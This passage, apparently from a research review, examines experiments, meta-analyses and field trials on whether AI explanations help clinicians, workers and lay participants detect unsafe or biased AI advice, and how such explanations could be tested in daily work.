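Next, specialists who were not taking part checked the cases. Without this check, researchers could mistake a reasonable difference of opinion for a failure to spot danger. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* recommends basing the definition of "unsafe" on a panel of experts, legal documents that show which decisions would make a doctor liable, or both.

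The researchers gave each doctor safe advice for four simulated patients and unsafe advice for two. The first recommendation was always safe, so that doctors would begin with some trust in the system. Each patient came with safe advice for some doctors and unsafe advice for others, so differences between patients alone could not explain why doctors responded differently to safe and unsafe advice. A third of the recommendations were unsafe, far more than a hospital would tolerate, so the doctors may have been more watchful than they would be at work.

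After seeing the advice, the doctors gave their final doses and said how far they agreed with the AI and whether they wanted a second opinion. They also said whether they would stop the AI's dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. This last question separates advice a doctor merely disagrees with from advice the doctor considers dangerous to the patient. Requests for help should be recorded separately because a doctor who calls a senior colleague has neither accepted nor rejected the advice.

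At the end, the researchers told the doctors that they had invented the recommendations. Otherwise, a doctor who believed the dangerous doses came from a real system might distrust useful systems later.

### What the doctors did

| | After safe advice (152 trials) | After unsafe advice (76 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Would stop the AI's dose | 29% | 83% |
| Asked for a second opinion | 36% | 57% |
| Average change in fluid dose (ml per hour) | 80 | 40 |
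| Average change in vasopressor dose (micrograms per kg per minute) | 0.01 | 0.08 |

Doctors followed 71% of safe advice and 17% of unsafe advice, counting advice as followed whenever the doctor would not have stopped it. That gives a d′ of 0.55 + 0.95 = 1.5, where d′ measures how well people tell good advice from bad. This is much higher than the 0.3 in the used-car experiment, probably because the doctors were experts and the unsafe doses were extreme.

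The abstract reports a larger contrast, with doctors rejecting 92% of unsafe recommendations and 29% of safe ones. But the 92% includes cases in which doctors asked for a second opinion without stopping the dose, and the 29% does not. Including those requests for safe advice too would raise the 29% to between 36% and 65%. Counting a request as a rejection also relies on the assumption that the colleague would reject the dose, which the researchers did not test. Many of the requests were not reactions to dangerous advice either, since doctors had asked for help in 40% of trials before they saw the AI's recommendation.

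Doctors did not stop 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations. They asked for help with about seven of those and accepted about six without further checks. Junior doctors, with less than five years in intensive care, stopped unsafe advice about as often as senior doctors (79% against 83%) but asked for a second opinion far more often (70% against 28%). A hospital that gave the tool to junior staff at night, when they had no senior colleague to call, would lose much of this protection.

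An unsafe dose recommendation can still influence doctors who reject it. The doctors changed their vasopressor doses eight times as much after unsafe advice as after safe advice. The average change after unsafe advice, 0.08, was twice the usual distance between one doctor's first dose and the group's average. Weight of advice, which measures how far a doctor moves towards the AI's dose as a fraction of the initial gap, did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. An extreme recommendation can therefore change a prescription a lot even if the doctor moves only part of the way towards it. The doctors who moved most tended to ask for a second opinion, which would offer some protection.

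The researchers also tested whether a colleague could talk doctors into accepting a dangerous dose. In one of the two unsafe cases, the experimenter playing the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, had intended to stop the dose but then agreed to let it go ahead. The study included too few doctors to estimate reliably how often such pressure works.

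The 83% is probably higher than a hospital could expect in daily work. The researchers acknowledge that borderline doses would be harder to spot. The doctors had no time pressure and had already chosen their own doses, which gave them something to compare the advice with. They also knew that nobody had tested the AI on new patients. The direct question about stopping the dose may have made them think about danger. The task was unusual, because intensive-care doctors generally set a target, such as a blood pressure, and leave the nurse to adjust the drugs.

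Most importantly, every trial included explanations, so the simulation cannot show whether they made the doctors more or less likely to stop unsafe doses.

### What eye tracking adds

The researchers looked for indirect evidence in the doctors' eye movements. If doctors used the explanations to detect dangerous advice, they might look at the explanations more when the advice was dangerous. The doctors wore glasses with cameras that recorded fixations, the moments when the eyes hold still on one thing. The equipment worked well enough for only 19 of the 38 doctors.

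Nagendran and colleagues found that these doctors fixated on the AI screen an average of 704 times in safe cases and 962 times in unsafe ones, a significant increase of 37%. Average fixations on the explanations rose from 75 to 94, which was not significant. The researchers attribute the extra attention almost entirely to the recommendation and conclude that the explanations did not appear to "rescue" the doctors when the advice was unsafe.

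A real increase in attention to the explanations is still quite possible. Going from 75 to 94 is an increase of 25%, and the researchers calculated afterwards that they had too few doctors to detect a difference reliably.

The explanations also gave doctors little reason to look longer, because the researchers showed the same ones for each patient whether the advice was safe or unsafe. They did this to avoid adding another condition to a small experiment. A real system would usually explain a different dose differently, and that difference might reveal the error, but the simulation could not test this. Nagendran and colleagues suggest a six-arm design in which safe and unsafe advice each come with a good explanation, a poor one or none. Measuring the effect of each of the four explanations separately would take at least ten arms.

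The doctors did not look significantly more at the patient's chart, the monitor or the mannequin after unsafe advice either. They had already examined all three and chosen a dose, so they may have recognised an extreme recommendation without checking anything again.

After the experiment, the doctors rated the explanations as a whole 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but their ratings of each kind did not correlate with how often they had looked at it. The three similar cases from the training data scored lowest, at 1.4, although they drew the most attention relative to their size on the screen. One likely reason for this attention is that they contained more text than the other explanations and took longer to read.

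Eye tracking shows whether people look at an explanation, which is one step towards a decision. An explanation that nobody looks at cannot help, but frequent fixations are ambiguous, because people look longer at things that are useful, confusing or wordy.

### Explanations of a biased model

To find out whether explanations reduce the harm from bad advice, researchers have to withhold them from some users. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues did this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), with 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including test results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause.

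Each clinician saw two patients without AI advice, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see the predictions with explanations based on the X-ray image, and 231 to see the predictions alone. Without AI, the clinicians were 73.0% accurate.

| Change from 73.0%, in percentage points (95% interval) | Prediction alone | Prediction with explanation |
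|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased model reduced performance by 11.3 points, about four times as much as the standard model improved it. Explanations recovered an estimated 2.3 of those points, with a 95% interval from a further loss of 2.7 to a recovery of 7.2. Explanations may therefore have helped somewhat, but even a 7.2-point recovery would leave a loss of about four points.

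Taken at face value, the averages in the table imply that an AI without explanations would lower clinicians' overall accuracy once more than about a fifth of its predictions were biased. With explanations, the threshold would be about a third. That would be a worthwhile gain, but the experiment was too imprecise to establish that it is real.

These explanations did contain a clue to the error. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they highlighted irrelevant parts of the image, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who noticed that the model was using the bones to diagnose a lung problem had a good reason to discount its prediction. Jabbour and colleagues' results suggest that few clinicians noticed this or drew that conclusion.

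This study is stronger evidence about explanations than the intensive-care simulation because it used random assignment and had many more participants. But the setting was less realistic, since clinicians answered a survey about written cases and half of the AI predictions they saw came from the biased model. The wrong predictions were also more plausible than an extreme overdose, which may be why so many clinicians accepted them.

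Nagendran and colleagues also cite a study of a tool for choosing antidepressants, in which explanations did not stop clinicians from following deliberately poor recommendations. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan and Marusich (2020) compared people given no AI prediction, a prediction alone, or a prediction with an explanation. People could tell to some extent when the AI was wrong, but explanations did not significantly change this ability.

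### When the explanation itself is wrong

Experimenters can also put deliberate errors in the explanation. An AI may give the right answer with a false reason, or the wrong answer with a reason that fits it. Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023) tested all four combinations of right and wrong advice with right and wrong explanations in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*. Their 136 participants, many of them birdwatchers, identified 12 birds from photographs. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer with an explanation and answered again. A short test beforehand classified 83 of them as experts and 53 as non-experts.

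Some participants saw a written description, such as "this is a bird with a yellow belly", and others saw the three training photographs that the model rated most similar. The researchers judged both kinds of explanation against the species the AI had named. They counted a description as wrong if it contained a factual error about that species, and the photographs as wrong if at least two showed a different species. An explanation could therefore count as right even if the AI's answer was wrong.

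Wrong explanations made people reject good advice. When non-experts were wrong at first and the AI was right, they switched to its answer 26 percentage points less often if the photographs did not match that answer. The drop was 16 points for experts, which could be due to chance. Errors in the written descriptions had little measurable effect, perhaps because spotting one requires knowing what the species looks like.

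When experts were right at first and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer 57% of the time if the photographs did not match the AI's answer, but only 29% of the time if the photographs matched. (One sentence in the paper states the opposite, but its averages and statistical model both show this pattern.) Three photographs of the same wrong species made the AI's mistake look well supported, so an explanation can be entirely consistent with the AI's answer and still make an expert more likely to accept an error.

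The mismatched photographs may have helped experts by pointing to the right answer as well as casting doubt on the AI's. In about 60% of the cases where both the advice and the photographs were wrong, the photographs matched the bird that the participant was trying to identify. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it compares good and bad explanations but cannot show whether either was better than none. Its AI was also wrong half the time, which made trusting it unusually risky.

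The insulin study shows that a bad explanation can also spoil good advice. He and colleagues measured how far the doses chosen by four junior and four senior doctors were from an expert panel's doses. The average error was 1.14 units without AI, 1.01 with the AI's dose and 0.89 with the dose and a real explanation. The improvement from adding the explanation was not significant.

In the ten cases with shuffled explanations, the AI's dose stayed the same, but each measurement was shown with the effect of a different one. Experts checked that none of the resulting statements could be true, even of a rare patient. The doctors did not know about the change. With these explanations, the system improved doctors' decisions less and in some cases made them worse, especially for junior doctors.

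This result is hard to interpret because the measure of benefit combines the accuracy of the dose with the doctor's confidence. A doctor who saw a nonsensical explanation, sensibly lost confidence and still chose a good dose would count as having benefited less. Eight doctors and ten cases are also too few to establish how much harm faulty explanations do. The finding is best read as a warning that junior doctors may have trouble ignoring a bad explanation.

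People may not notice smaller faults in explanations. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people line charts that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. Highlighting was meant to show which part of each chart determined the AI's choice, but it overlapped with the true region by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. After 20 practice charts, participants predicted the AI's choice for 20 more. They did worse with 70% overlap than with 100%, but no worse with 55% than with 70%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive.

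Even fully correct highlighting helped only some participants predict well. The task measured understanding, not the rejection of bad advice, but the result suggests that making an explanation moderately more faithful to the model may make no difference to users. Nagendran and colleagues describe an experiment by Shafti and colleagues that suggests something similar about decisions. AI advice influenced people more when it came with an explanation, but the explanation's quality seemed to make no difference.

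Incorrect explanations can also do lasting harm. Baer and colleagues summarise an experiment in which people classified buildings by architectural style with an AI's help. Those who had seen incorrect written explanations did worse when they later did the task alone. Evaluators would miss this harm if they stopped testing once the AI advice ended.

### Explanations that users can check

Most of these explanations described what the model had done and left users to judge whether that was reasonable. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only as far as they let people verify the advice. In the studies it examines, the only explanations that made a person and an AI together more accurate than either alone were ones that helped the person check the advice. For example, a note on where to look on an X-ray, and what to look for, gives a doctor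 something to check, whereas a list of influential measurements does not let the doctor confirm that a dose is right.

Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested notes of this kind in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*. In their study, 56 medical students, resident physicians and senior doctors judged whether each of 24 chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs. The AI gave wrong advice on six of the X-rays. The researchers limited errors to a quarter of the cases because participants who saw errors half the time might have treated the AI as unreliable from the start. They spread the errors evenly through the session and did not tell participants how accurate the AI was.

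Half the participants could open an evidence card that named a region to inspect and the visual signs to look for there, such as a blunted angle at the lower edge of the lung. The card gave no diagnosis, confidence score or heatmap. The other half saw the same screen without the card.

| When the AI was wrong | Without evidence card | With evidence card |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze switches between the advice and the X-ray | 6.04 | 8.52 |
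| Time spent looking at the X-ray (seconds) | 4.26 | 5.12 |
| Accepted the advice with no recorded check | 37.5% | 31.0% |
| Made a recorded check, then rejected the advice | 17.3% | 25.0% |
| Rejected the advice | 51.2% | 56.5% |

With the card, participants looked back and forth between the advice and the X-ray about 40% more often and spent 20% longer on the X-ray. Both effects were larger when the AI was wrong. Participants also took longer to decide overall, so the share of decision time they spent on the X-ray did not change.

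The figures for recorded checks are less reliable because opening the card counted as a check, and only one group had a card to open. That group could appear more careful without examining the X-ray any more closely.

Whether looking back led to better decisions is much less clear. The card group rejected wrong advice about five percentage points more often, but a rough 95% interval, which treats every decision as independent, runs from 5 points less often to 16 points more often. Han and colleagues do not present the difference as an improvement in diagnosis. They also do not establish whether the people who looked back more made better decisions. Someone guessing between the two possible answers would have rejected half of the wrong advice, and neither group did much better.

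Some features of the experiment could have hidden a benefit. The card group included more students (15 of 28, against 11 of 28), who may have been less able to interpret what they saw when they looked again. The correct answers came from labels in a public collection of X-rays, not from a new expert diagnosis, so some of the "wrong" advice may have been right. Everyone also saw the same advice for each X-ray, so the six images with wrong advice may have been harder or easier than the rest.

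The intensive-care doctors stopped most of the dangerous doses without looking back at the patient's data any more than usual. The card group looked back more but still accepted over 40% of the wrong advice. Doctors can recognise an extreme dose from what they already know, but a second look at a subtle X-ray helps only those who can read it. Checking is therefore most likely to help users who can judge the evidence but would otherwise have overlooked it.

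A trial that measured decisions could test this. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 51.2% to 56.5%, it would need about 1,350 decisions on wrong advice in each group, eight times as many as Han and colleagues had. If each clinician saw six wrong recommendations, that would require at least 225 clinicians in each group.

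## Across many studies, when do explanations help?

Few single experiments are large enough to detect a modest effect, so researchers average the results of many in a meta-analysis. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI's help. Whether the AI's output came with an explanation made no significant difference to the average result.

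### Better than people alone, worse than the AI

Vaccaro and colleagues compared people who had AI help with two baselines:

augmentation = performance together − performance of people alone

synergy = performance together − performance of people alone or the AI alone, whichever is better

To average scores from very different tasks, the researchers used Hedges' g, which is each difference divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a small correction for sample size. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

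Average augmentation was 0.64 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.74), but average synergy was −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07). So AI help improved people's performance, but either the people or the AI would have done better alone. Both can happen at once, as in the first of these two tasks from an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
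| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

People judging hotel reviews gained 14 points from using the AI but would have gained 18 by always copying it. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. The pooled results fit this idea, with synergy averaging 0.46 where people were better than the AI and −0.54 where the AI was better.

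Human review can still improve safety when synergy is negative. A doctor who rejects much good AI advice on minor matters but stops the rare lethal dose could lower average accuracy and still save lives. Synergy also doesn't isolate what an explanation contributes.

### Two meta-analyses that disagree about explanations

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers focus less on explanations and more on which tasks people and AI should each do. Their evidence is too weak to justify giving up on explanations, because they compared results with and without explanations that could also differ in their tasks, participants and AI systems. The average effect can also be near zero if explanations help in some settings and do harm in others. About 98% of the variation in synergy reflected real differences between results rather than chance.

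A newer analysis by the same researchers did find significantly larger augmentation when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find papers on generative AI and extract the numbers. By 26 October 2026, the agents had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. Average augmentation was 0.53 and average synergy was −0.35, much as before, although only 171 results included how the AI performed alone.

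The link between explanations and augmentation may have little to do with the explanations themselves. Augmentation is how much better people do with AI help than without it, so it includes the benefit of the AI's answer. It was also larger when the AI was better than people at the task. If the studies with explanations used stronger AI, they would show larger gains even if nobody read the explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many study characteristics separately, without correcting for the number of tests, and call these findings exploratory. They report no corresponding link between explanations and synergy.

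Errors by the AI agents are probably a smaller concern. An agent built on a different company's model rechecked the numbers from 30 papers and found no incorrect mean, standard deviation or sample size.

### Explanations with outcome feedback

Outcome feedback means telling users the right answer after they make a decision. It could make explanations more useful by letting people learn which ones accompany bad advice. A fraud analyst might discover that the AI is usually wrong when its main reason is a new delivery address. Without feedback, the analyst could see that reason many times without learning how reliable it is.

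Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, went back to the 74 studies in the 2024 meta-analysis to see whether feedback mattered. In the typical study, participants made about 30 decisions in a single session, with no practice and no feedback. Only ten studies had any condition with feedback. Among the results from conditions with explanations, synergy differed sharply:

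| Conditions with explanations | Number of results | Synergy (g) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| With outcome feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Without outcome feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

A credible interval contains the true value with 95% probability, if the statistical model is right. The interval for explanations with feedback includes zero, so people and AI may not have achieved synergy even in that case. There is stronger evidence that feedback goes with better results in conditions with explanations, where the estimated difference was 0.60 (0 to 0.94), with a 97% probability of being above zero. In conditions without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

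None of the 74 studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not. Researchers who provided feedback may also have chosen tasks on which people outperform AI, and such tasks are themselves associated with much higher synergy. Berger and colleagues checked 12 such differences between studies by adding each to the analysis alongside feedback, and the direction of the result never changed. But adding them one at a time can't rule out several differences acting together, or differences that nobody recorded. The 24 results also come from at most ten studies, so one or two unusual tasks could account for much of the pattern.

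The insulin-adviser experiment is a small counterexample. Its volunteers received feedback during practice, and explanations still made them follow wrong advice more often. A proper test would randomly assign people to one of four groups, with or without explanations and with or without feedback. The quantity of interest is then:

extra benefit from feedback = (explained − unexplained, with feedback) − (explained − unexplained, without feedback)

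Researchers should calculate this especially for later decisions, after people have had time to learn, because an average over all decisions mixes beginners' mistakes with decisions made after learning. Only three of the ten studies with feedback tracked how people's use of the AI changed over time.

Even if feedback works in an experiment, it may be hard to provide at work. Berger and colleagues note that delayed or unreliable feedback hinders learning. Hospitals, for example, often don't find out whether the patients they sent home were ill.

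### What the medical reviews add

Medical experiments tend to recruit people who know the work. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 health professionals. Of the 13 studies that tested whether explanations affected performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline.

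These counts don't show the size of the effects, and they give precise and imprecise studies equal weight. A finding of "no effect" may mean that the study was too small to detect one. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept the AI's mistakes, yet two of those three are among the five that found better performance overall. Clinicians in those two studies presumably gained more from following good advice more often than they lost from following bad advice more often. Whether patients would benefit depends on how often the AI is wrong and how much harm its errors do.

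Expertise may explain some of the disagreement between studies. Six studies in the review found that AI assistance improved non-experts' performance more than experts', two found the opposite, and nine found similar effects. Those comparisons are about AI assistance in general, but AuntMinnieEurope's news report *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes an experiment whose researchers thought explanations might most help internal and emergency medicine doctors, who are not X-ray specialists.

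Ud Din and colleagues report much more favorable results for medical images. They classed 23 of the 34 studies that explicitly measured decisions as positive. But one of the 23 is the study of neurosurgeons in which the AI's answer alone produced most of the gain, so a study classed as positive may show only that the AI helped.

The quality of the studies is also poor. Ud Din and colleagues rated only 8 of their 51 studies as having a low risk of bias, meaning the design had few features likely to distort the result. They automatically rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as high-risk, even if it was otherwise well designed, and 33 of the 51 had ten clinicians or fewer.

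Most of the positive results in the eight better studies were for trust, satisfaction or perceived usefulness. Three of the studies reported what happened to diagnoses. In the study of neurosurgeons, diagnoses did not improve significantly when researchers added explanations to the AI's answer. In a study of breast cancer diagnosis with 28 clinicians, more detailed explanations were harder to understand and lowered diagnostic agreement. In the third study, which took place in a working emergency department, doctors did not change their diagnoses.

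Safety results were also mixed. Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting incorrect predictions. Explanations helped in two of these studies, made the problem worse in two, had no effect in one and had mixed effects in one. In the two where they helped, the researchers had designed the display to make clinicians question the advice. One display presented contrasting arguments, as in a court case.

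### The cost of checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) propose a reason why explanations work in some studies and not in others. They argue that overreliance is partly a strategic choice. A user can do the task alone, follow the AI without checking, or use the explanation to check the AI. Explanations reduce overreliance when they make checking easy enough to be worth the effort.

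A simple inequality captures the idea. Checking is worthwhile if:

chance that the AI is wrong × chance that the check reveals it × loss avoided > cost of checking

Suppose an AI is wrong in one case out of ten, a check reveals half of its errors, and catching an error saves the user 40 minutes of later work. Checking then saves an average of 0.1 × 0.5 × 40 = 2 minutes of later work per case. If checking means reading the case file for five minutes, a user who wants to save time will follow the AI without checking. If an explanation cuts the check to one minute, checking saves time overall.

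If the AI improves until it is wrong in only one case out of fifty, the check is worth just 24 seconds and the same user stops checking, even though the remaining errors may be as dangerous as before. The calculation also uses the user's own losses, which may be much smaller than those of a patient or a customer.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account with online participants who solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. When the mazes were hard, people who saw explanations followed wrong advice less often than people who saw only the AI's answer. When the explanations were hard to understand, people used them less and overreliance rose. Paying a bonus for correct answers reduced overreliance. Participants were willing to give up some pay to work with an AI whose explanations were easier to understand.

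The maze is close to an ideal case because finding a route through a large maze takes a long time, but anyone can trace a proposed route and see whether a wall blocks it. Few explanations at work come this close to proving an answer right. A feature attribution for a drug dose does not, so by this account it should do little to reduce overreliance.

### How long people look

Another online experiment suggests that people put little effort into checking. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), 283 people predicted whether university students would drop out. They answered first, then saw the advice of an AI that was right 73% of the time. Most also saw which facts about the student had influenced the advice, shown as coloured highlighting, a bar chart or text.

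Participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's explanation in 45% of cases. The researchers hid an instruction in one explanation to see who was reading, and 87% of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check missed it. They did about as well on the task as in-person participants in an earlier study, so they weren't simply careless.

Everyone who missed the hidden instruction had already chosen the answer that the AI then recommended. Across the whole experiment, people took about half as long to make their final decision when the AI agreed with them. This is what we would expect if people weigh the effort of checking an explanation against what they might learn from it, because they expect to learn little from the reasons for an answer they already hold. An explanation is therefore least likely to help when the person and the AI have made the same mistake.

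The format also affected how long people took to make the final decision. Highlighting nearly doubled the time compared with no explanation, and text roughly quadrupled it, although both conveyed the same kind of information. Someone with many cases to review might read the highlighting and skip the text.

### Experiments in which explanations helped

The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from two preregistered experiments, with plans published in advance, in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). Workers at an electronics factory looked for defects in pictures of products, and radiologists looked for lung lesions in chest X-rays. Some saw only the AI's assessment, while others also saw a heatmap of the parts of the image that influenced it.

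| Experiment | Assessments | Gain from adding the heatmap, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Factory workers | 9,600 | 7.7 (3.3 to 12.0) |
| Radiologists | 5,650 | 4.7 (1.1 to 8.3) |

These gains are on top of any benefit from the AI's answer, and the participants were experts doing a version of their own work. The results are also consistent with the idea that explanations help when they make the AI's answer easier to check. Looking at one marked spot on a circuit board is much faster than searching the whole board for a faulty part.

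Explanations helped laypeople in a task with higher imaginary stakes. In *Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior in a high-risk decision task*, Leichtmann, Humer and colleagues (2023) sent 410 online participants on a virtual mushroom hunt. An AI app classified each mushroom from its picture, and participants had to pick only the edible ones. Those who also saw highlighted parts of the picture and example images made better choices than those who saw only the classification. Teaching people how the AI worked made no difference to their choices. Here too, the explanation gave people something to compare with the mushroom, which the general lesson about AI did not.

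A large study of brain scans is harder to interpret. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024), 125 radiologists, other doctors and medical trainees looked for bleeding in 50 head scans. Each participant read every scan in three separate sessions: without AI, with the AI's prediction, and with the prediction plus annotations on the scan. Annotated advice reduced underreliance and improved diagnoses, particularly in the more difficult cases with bleeding.

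*The Lancet Digital Health* has since published the trial. According to *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026), correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a right diagnosis by 1.84 (95% interval 1.49 to 2.28). With this improvement, a doctor who would otherwise be right 75% of the time would be right about 85% of the time. Because the comparison is with no AI, the figure includes the effect of the AI's answer as well as the annotations. It also covers only cases in which the AI was right, so it doesn't measure whether annotations help doctors catch the AI's errors.

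The conclusion in the study's title also depends on the mix of cases. The AI was right on 80% of the scans, so participants had four times as many chances to reject good advice as to accept bad advice. Underreliance could therefore lower the total score more than overreliance, even if each piece of bad advice did more harm.

Annotations didn't make reading scans significantly faster. Participants took an estimated 1.8 seconds less per scan with correct annotated advice than without AI (interval from 3.8 seconds less to 0.2 seconds more). Easier checking doesn't necessarily save time overall, because people may respond by checking more.

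In all these experiments, the explanation showed people where to look or gave them pictures to compare. That may be why the explanations helped, but it complicates the conclusion, because a mark on the faulty part of a circuit board is both a reason for the AI's answer and a more precise answer. None of the reported comparisons used a placebo, such as a mark in a random place.

The account is also hard to reconcile with the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, in which X-ray explanations highlighted irrelevant regions such as bone. Glancing at a highlighted region takes little effort, yet the explanations did not significantly reduce the harm from a biased model. Clinicians may have found the highlighting hard to interpret, which would have made checking harder, but the same argument could be used to defend the account whenever an explanation fails.

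To test the account fairly, researchers would have to measure the effort of checking before they measure decisions. They could ask users to verify a set of AI answers, with and without the explanation, and record how long users take and how many errors they find. If the account is right, an explanation that makes verification faster without making it less accurate should lead users who have other things to do to follow fewer wrong answers.

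## How are explanations tested in daily work?

In almost all the experiments described so far, researchers arranged the sessions and chose the cases. In daily work, people have queues, habits and colleagues, and their decisions take effect. A field trial tests the explanation under those conditions, but it produces results more slowly and gives researchers less control.

### What a simulation leaves out

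Workload can change how people treat advice. IESE Business School describes a study of the pricing software used by managers at the clothing retailer Zara, based on records from seven sales campaigns. Most managers departed from the software's recommendations more often when they had too many to check, though one might expect overloaded managers to simply accept them.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, analysed the records of a small-business lender where loan officers make the final decision after seeing an AI's recommendation. The officers added less to profits when they were mentally tired or when their own interests diverged from the company's. They added more when they had gathered "soft" information, which a borrower's standard records don't contain.

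Most experiments end before users form habits. Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that a more accurate AI can lead to worse results from the person and AI together, because it gives people less reason to check its advice. Someone who studies an explanation carefully on the first day may no longer read explanations after six months of good advice.

Colleagues also influence whether people follow an algorithm's advice. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, a guide to 39 papers in the journal *Management Science*, summarises a field study of ridesharing drivers who received an algorithm's advice on where to find passengers. The drivers followed the advice less often when other drivers were doing something different.

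The cases also change, sometimes abruptly. The Covid-19 pandemic began halfway through a trial of explanations at Portugal's public employment service, so a model trained on earlier job seekers was then assessing people entering a very different labour market.

### From silent running to release

Organisations usually introduce a risky system in stages. During silent running, also called shadow mode, the AI processes live cases but staff don't see its output. The organisation can measure how often the AI and unaided staff are wrong on current cases, and estimate how long a trial would need to run to collect enough wrong recommendations. It can also check the explanations for reasons that staff are likely to dispute. It can't learn how staff respond to the explanations at this stage.

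In a limited pilot, a few users see the advice and the explanation, ideally with a second person checking their decisions. A pilot is too small to measure safety, but it can show that people never open the explanation or that the advice doesn't affect them. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports a field experiment in selective college admissions in which showing a more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's average chance of admission. If staff give the AI's output so little weight, explaining it is unlikely to change many decisions.

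The next step is a randomised trial with a comparison group that sees the AI's answers without explanations. The organisation keeps monitoring after release because a trial covers only the users, cases and software version at the time.

### Randomising cases, users or sites

Researchers can decide at random which cases come with an explanation, which users see explanations, or which workplaces have them.

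Randomising which cases come with explanations is the most efficient choice, because it compares each user with themselves. However, what users learn from explanations can carry over to cases without them. Suppose explanations teach fraud analysts to distrust the AI's advice about new delivery addresses, and this raises their detection of bad advice from 50% to 60%. If half of this improvement carries over to cases without explanations, detection there rises to 55%, and the trial measures a gain of 5 points instead of 10. Carry-over can also exaggerate the benefit, because analysts who get used to explanations may check less carefully when one is missing.

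Randomising users prevents this within one person's work, but colleagues talk to each other. An analyst with explanations may tell the next desk what the AI gets wrong. Randomising whole sites largely stops such leaks, at a heavy statistical cost, because people at one site share managers, local conditions and types of case. A standard formula gives the cost:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of decisions per site and ρ is the share of the variation in results that lies between sites. Dividing the total number of decisions by the design effect gives the number of independent decisions that would be equally informative. With 1,000 decisions at each of six sites and a ρ of only 0.01, the design effect is about 11, so the 6,000 decisions are as informative as about 550 independent ones.

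A trial can also randomise both workers and cases. In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) randomly assigned analysts at Peru's environmental enforcement agency to lists of cases drawn up by managers or by an algorithm. They separately randomised which cases came with a suggested completion date. The algorithm's lists reduced timely completion by 5 percentage points, while the suggested dates raised it by about 4.

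The agency didn't test explanations, but the design would suit them. Some users would never see explanations, and the rest would see them on a random half of their cases. Comparing the two groups' decisions on cases without explanations would directly measure the carry-over from explained cases.

### Two algorithms at a fashion company

The best-known field experiment on understandable algorithms took place at Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade. Employees called allocators decide how many of each product to send to each store. DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) gave them recommendations from two algorithms, one they could understand and one they couldn't (*Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*).

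In *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, Brown describes the two algorithms that gave allocators recommendations. For half of the decisions, the recommendation was a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. For the other half, it came from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales along with promotions, holidays and other information. Both made recommendations that conflicted with the allocators' first judgements.

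When allocators felt very uncertain about demand, they accepted more recommendations from the model they couldn't understand and performed better with it. With the simple average, stores ran out of stock more often, sold fewer items and took in less revenue. DeStefano and colleagues compared the algorithms where both performed about equally well, so they attribute the losses to allocators overruling good advice.

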